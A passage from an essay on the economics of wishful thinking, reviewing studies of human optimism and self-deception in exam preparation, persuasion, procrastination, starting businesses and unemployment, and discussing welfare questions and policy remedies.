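| 85% | Studies: 55 | Studies: 55 |
| Average | 18.3 | 20 |

Here ignorance is slightly better than knowledge, because it helps the middle woman more than it hurts the first, who wastes her time on an exam she will probably fail. If the lowest chance were 10 per cent and the highest 100, knowledge would be better, by 23.3 to 20. So confidence helps people whose chances are slightly too low for them to start otherwise, and harms people whose chances are poor.

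A woman who has already had discouraging news would have to forget it to stay optimistic, and that can backfire. Suppose that half the time she gets a bad mark in a practice exam, which means her chance is 40 per cent, and otherwise her chance is 48 per cent. If she remembers bad marks, she studies whenever she can't recall one. If she always forgets them and knows she does, she learns nothing from not recalling one, so she puts her chance at 44 per cent and never studies. Bénabou and Tirole describe this as self-doubt spoiling good news. If she forgot her bad marks but trusted her memory, she would study every time, so self-deception works better for people who don't know they do it.

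The model itself also limits the argument. Someone who gave no extra weight to the present would study at 40 per cent anyway and would gain nothing from a false belief. If a person only needs to pass, thinking that she is brilliant may lead her to do less work, so the useful error for her is defensive pessimism, or underestimating her ability.

Gassen and colleagues cite work by Lench and others in which students with higher hopes for their results studied better. But students who study well also have good reason to expect good results, so their studying may explain their hopes.

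### Convincing other people

People may overrate themselves because it helps them convince others, an idea that the biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel developed. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested this idea by giving people an intelligence test. They told some test-takers that they could later earn money by persuading other participants, who played employers, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being among the top two in their group, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty.

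Participants who expected to persuade others were more overconfident than the rest. The experimenters also gave people imprecise feedback on their results, which by chance raised some people's confidence and lowered others'. Higher confidence made people more persuasive when they met the employers face to face. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a separate experiment, where people also looked for feedback in a way that made good news more likely.

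This is the best evidence that a motivated belief can benefit the person who holds it, because the experimenters varied both the reason to be confident and the confidence itself. But that person gains by misleading someone else. If every candidate for a job overrates herself, the employer chooses less well, and much of the advantage to each candidate disappears.

### Healthy minds and evolution

In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people typically see themselves, their control over events and their future a little too favourably, and that these "positive illusions" help to keep them healthy. Bénabou and Tirole cite supporting studies in which most healthy people were somewhat too optimistic and it was mainly depressed people who were realistic. These findings don't show whether depression removes people's illusions or losing the illusions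 makes people depressed.

The psychologists Colvin and Block objected in 1994 that much of the evidence lacked a good measure of the truth, which is needed to show that a belief is an illusion. Harris and Hahn later strengthened this objection by showing that comparing a group with its own average can make accurate people look optimistic. Generally cheerful people tend to have better health, including lower rates of high blood pressure, heart attacks and strokes, but they need not believe anything false.

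Another argument is that natural selection favoured wishful thinking. The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett concluded in 2009 that positive illusions were the best candidates for false beliefs that might have helped our ancestors because they were false. Error management theory, a related idea, holds that when mistakes are unavoidable, evolution should favour the less harmful kind. People put up with smoke alarms that go off when they burn toast because an alarm that misses a fire would be much worse.

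Suppose a hunter gains 100 if she succeeds and loses 20 if she fails. She should try whenever her chance of success is better than one in six. A hunter who overrates her chances will rarely miss a good opportunity, but neither will one who judges them correctly and weighs the gain against the loss. Overrating her chances helps a hunter only if something would stop her from acting on an accurate belief, such as fear or the weak will in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

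Gassen and colleagues also report objections by Jefferson, who doubts that the benefits of optimism about health outweigh the harms. In one study, smokers who were too optimistic about lung cancer were less likely to have a plan to quit. Even if the evolutionary argument is right, it is little evidence of what is good for people now. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that overconfidence may have led people to explore or fight when doing so was a bad risk for them but good for the species.

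### Work put off

According to the motivation argument, optimism about success makes people work harder, but expecting a task to take little work should make them work less hard. Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2024) tested this in *Motivated Procrastination* with 367 participants, mostly students in Munich and Berlin.

The task was to turn rows of six numbers into letters, using a code that changed with every row. Everyone had to complete 40 rows plus a number of extra rows, which the computer picked at random from the multiples of 8 from 8 to 80. They would learn this number only four weeks later, and anyone who didn't finish would earn nothing. In the first session, the computer gave each person a hint by comparing her number with three of the nine she hadn't been given and telling her how many were higher and how many were lower.

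Two weeks later the researchers reminded some participants of their hint and left the others to remember it. All of them estimated the probability that their extra work was light, meaning 40 rows or fewer, and could earn €6 for accuracy. The researchers then offered to let them do up to 40 rows that day. Nobody had expected this offer, so people can't have chosen their beliefs to excuse putting the work off.

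The table compares their answers with the correct ones, which follow from how the computer chose the hints. A hint counts as bad if at least two of the three other numbers were lower.

| Hint | Correct chance that the work is light (average) | Reminded | Not reminded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 14% | 41% | 51% |
| Good | 86% | 58% | 57% |

People without a reminder seem to have ignored bad hints altogether, but they remembered good ones about as well as people with a reminder did. Ordinary forgetting would have affected both kinds of hint. Even people who had just reread a bad hint were much too hopeful, but people with good hints were too pessimistic, so much of the error came from giving any hint too little weight.

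Optimists did less work. People completed about 30 rows on average in the second session. Those without a reminder completed about 2.3 fewer rows than similar people with one and were about 12 percentage points less likely to complete all 40.

It is less clear that this hurt them. Suppose a woman has 100 rows to do, and the unpleasantness of a session grows with the square of the number of rows in it. Doing 30 now and 70 later is only about 3 per cent more unpleasant than doing 32 and 68. In return, she spends two weeks expecting a lighter task. Cordes and colleagues measured neither the extra unpleasantness nor the comfort of that expectation, and they say putting the work off may have been the better choice for the person.

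### Businesses that should not have started

Starting a business is a much bigger decision. *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2019) used a survey that asked British people every year from 1991 to 2008 whether they expected to be better or worse off financially in a year's time, and the next year asked whether they were. It classed people who regularly expected more than they got as optimists. It measured their optimism while they were still employees, so a later business failure could not affect the score.

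In a study by Dawson and colleagues, 618 of 7,985 people later became self-employed business owners, and they had been more optimistic than the rest. The less optimistic half of these owners earned about 32 per cent more than the more optimistic half, after the researchers allowed for differences such as past earnings and hours worked. Among people who remained employees, optimists earned slightly more. The researchers attribute this to luck, because someone who has an unusually bad year looks like an optimist in the survey, and their earnings then recover.

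Optimistic business owners can earn less than realistic ones even if they are equally good at business. Suppose everyone earns £1,700 a month in a job and has an idea for a business. A realist starts hers only if it would earn more than £1,700. An optimist who overestimates her earnings by £400 starts hers if it would earn more than £1,300. Optimists therefore start businesses that earn between £1,300 and £1,700, which realists would not. These businesses lower the optimists' average earnings.

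The study can't show that desire made these people optimistic. But their optimism seems to be a general trait, since they were also more likely to divorce and to smoke heavily. Wanting to be their own boss could explain why some accepted low earnings, but not why they had overestimated their income year after year as employees.

### Job seekers who expect to be back at work soon

Spinnewijn (2014), in *Unemployed but Optimistic*, compared how long 1,487 unemployed people in Michigan and Maryland expected to take to find work with how long they actually took. On average they expected 6.8 weeks but took more than 23. Only one in ten expected to need more than three months, but half of the whole group did.

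People who expect to be out of work for only a few weeks have little reason to save beforehand or to spend carefully now. The effect on how hard they look for work depends on what they are optimistic about. A woman might think that she has an 80 per cent chance of finding a job soon without much effort and an 85 per cent chance if she tries hard, when the true figures are 30 and 50. She overestimates her chances but underestimates how much effort would improve them, so she tries less than she should. Spinnewijn reported in *Labor Seminars Amsterdam* (2009), the abstract of an earlier talk, that unemployed people do make both errors. If so, their optimism discourages effort, whereas Bénabou and Tirole expect confidence to encourage it. Estimates of the harm come from models, though, because the survey did not change anyone's beliefs to see what they would do.

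Later data suggest that hope only partly explains job seekers' mistaken beliefs. Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2020), in *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, followed 948 unemployed Americans between 2012 and 2019. At the start of unemployment, people's beliefs about their chances of finding work were about right on average. People who had been out of work for a long time were too optimistic, because those with poor prospects overrated their chances and did not lower their estimates as the months went by. People with good prospects tended to underrate their chances.

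Suppose 100 people are looking for work. Half have a 60 per cent chance of finding it in any three months and half have a 20 per cent chance, but all of them think their chance is 40 per cent. At first the group is right on average. After three months 60 people are left, mostly from the weaker half, and their average chance is 33 per cent. After six months 40 are left, and their average chance is 28 per cent. They still think it is 40 per cent, so on average they have become too optimistic without changing their beliefs.

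A job seeker reasoning by Bayes' rule would lower her estimate of her chances after each month without finding work. Those who don't are making a mistake, but wishful thinking would not explain why the strongest candidates were too pessimistic. Mueller and colleagues calculated that correcting everybody's beliefs would cut the share of workers unemployed for more than six months by 2 to 3 percentage points.

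### Does the amount matter?

Economists often suggest that moderate optimism is healthy but extreme optimism is dangerous. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 2007 study by Puri and Robinson, in which more optimistic Americans worked more, saved more and expected to retire later. Puri and Robinson measured optimism by comparing people's estimates of their own lifespans with life tables. Moderate optimists managed their money sensibly, while extreme optimists had financial habits that most people would call imprudent.

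This fits the betting example, in which a slight exaggeration cost the woman almost nothing and a large one cost her a lot. But someone who expects to live to 95 has reason to save more and retire later, so the good habits of moderate optimists may follow from this particular belief. Someone equally optimistic about her pay rises or lottery tickets should save less. Some people also know that they are healthier than the tables assume, so they are not optimists.

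The kind of optimism probably matters as much as the amount. Optimism seems most likely to help when it gets people to do something worthwhile that they would otherwise put off, and most likely to harm when it persuades them that they don't need to do anything.

### Who decides whether it was a mistake?

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the woman with £1,000 from the earlier example does best to believe that her 60 per cent chance is 82 per cent. Judged by money alone, that belief makes the bet worse for her than losing £100. If her feelings while she waits count as much as the result, the belief leaves her as well off as a gift of about £56 would, compared with £20 for a realist. So whether she is much better or much worse off than a realist depends on whether her feelings count.

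A wishful bettor can't settle for herself whether her belief helps or harms her. Economists usually judge what is good for people by what they choose, but she chose her stake because she believed something false. If we ask her while she is hopeful, she will say it is a good bet, because she can't take account of a mistake she doesn't know she is making. If we ask her after she has lost, she will probably regret the bet, but she may give too little weight to the comfort she has already had from her belief.

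One approach counts hope and dread, as well as money, as part of a person's welfare. Cordes and colleagues point out that, on this view, someone who puts off work because she expects there to be little of it may be accepting a harder day later in exchange for a happier fortnight now. She may also refuse to commit to an earlier start because the commitment would spoil her hopes.

The other answer is to judge people's lives by what is actually likely to happen to them. Spinnewijn takes this view and imagines a government that sets policy using job seekers' true chances of finding work, while the job seekers act on their own more hopeful estimates. Spinnewijn calls this government paternalistic, but adds that the same lessons hold if people's own expectations also get some weight.

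I think comfort should count as a benefit, but wishful thinkers can still make mistakes. The first answer shows only that a false belief could do more good than harm. People would hold the beliefs that are best for them only if something in their minds weighed comfort against harm, and there is little sign of this. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, people fooled themselves about as much when they were paid more for accuracy. A belief formed this way may do more good than harm, but only by luck.

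To judge whether wishful beliefs harm people, it might help to ask them in advance, before they have bad news to avoid, whether they would want to know the truth. Charles Darwin made it a rule to write down at once any fact that went against his theories, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. A person who adopts a rule like this while thinking clearly has shown that she would rather know, and her choice deserves respect, as does an equally considered choice not to know.

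The argument from comfort is weaker when wishful beliefs harm other people. The students in Islam's study, who played down the danger of visiting cafés, could have infected people who got no comfort from that belief. Overconfident chief executives lost their shareholders' money. Bénabou and Tirole warn that denial can also spread until a whole firm or country ignores a danger. If a manager's colleagues ignore a problem, the firm's future gets worse, which gives her a stronger reason to ignore it too.

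Some mistakes may help other people. For example, competitors may learn something from a doomed business. However, Dawson and colleagues cite research showing that most new businesses stay small and do not innovate, and they urge governments to be cautious about encouraging people to start them.

### What might help

Warnings are the usual remedy, and they seem to work best when people can't easily put them out of mind. In the experiment by Cordes and colleagues, a single reminder lowered people's hopes after a bad hint by 10 percentage points, and these lower hopes led them to work more, but their estimates were still nearly three times too high. Islam's summary of the health risks of COVID-19 made students more worried but no less likely to visit a café. Cordes and colleagues suggest that a reminder has to reach people after the bad news but before they suppress it. Mueller and colleagues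 cite trials in which information helped unemployed people widen their search or find work, although better information about vacancies can also help people whose hopes are realistic.

If comfort counts as a benefit, a warning that takes it away does some harm. The warning is still worthwhile when people can act on it, as job seekers can by saving or applying for more jobs. A warning about something that nobody can change may only make people miserable.

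Paying people for accuracy makes sense if they distort their beliefs less when mistakes cost them more, but the evidence for this is mixed. Engelmann and colleagues found that larger bonuses hardly reduced wishful thinking, except perhaps among participants who could look more carefully. Zimmermann, however, found that people who had suppressed bad results from an intelligence test recalled them better when the reward was larger, so they had not completely forgotten them. Outside laboratories, accuracy can be rewarded only where someone knows the truth, which is possible for a company's sales forecasts but not for a person's hopes about her marriage.

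A third possibility is default testing, in which doctors carry out a test unless the patient objects. Defaults generally raise participation, and they help people who would like to know but never get round to asking. They do less for someone who wants to keep a hopeful belief, because she has a reason to object. They may also push a hesitant person into learning something she can't forget. That risk seems worth taking for a treatable infection that patients can pass on, but default testing is much harder to justify for Huntington disease, where most people at risk decline the test and doctors can't yet slow the illness.

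Mandatory protection can help people without changing what they believe. Under Akerlof and Dickens's rule about safety equipment, for example, the worker stays calm and is also safe. Compulsory unemployment insurance could do the same. Suppose a policy pays £1,000 to anyone out of work for more than three months. Half of Spinnewijn's job seekers took longer than that to find work, so covering people like them would cost an insurer about £500 each. But nine in ten didn't expect to take that long, and few of them would pay £500 for the policy. Spinnewijn therefore warns that private insurers may offer too little cover, because they have to sell what people think they need.

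Spinnewijn also argues that it might make sense for unemployment benefits to rise the longer a person is out of work. The usual worry, that people will look for work less hard if they know more money is coming, hardly applies to optimists, because they don't expect to be unemployed long enough to receive it. The extra money would still reach them when they need it most.

Both views of comfort favour this kind of protection over forcing people to face the truth. But benefits give people less reason to look for work, and those who judged their chances correctly may have to pay for cover they don't need. Spinnewijn's calculations also assume that the government knows how wrong people are. Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that these errors vary a good deal, with the strongest candidates too gloomy and the weakest too hopeful, so a policy designed for the average job seeker would suit neither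 group very well.
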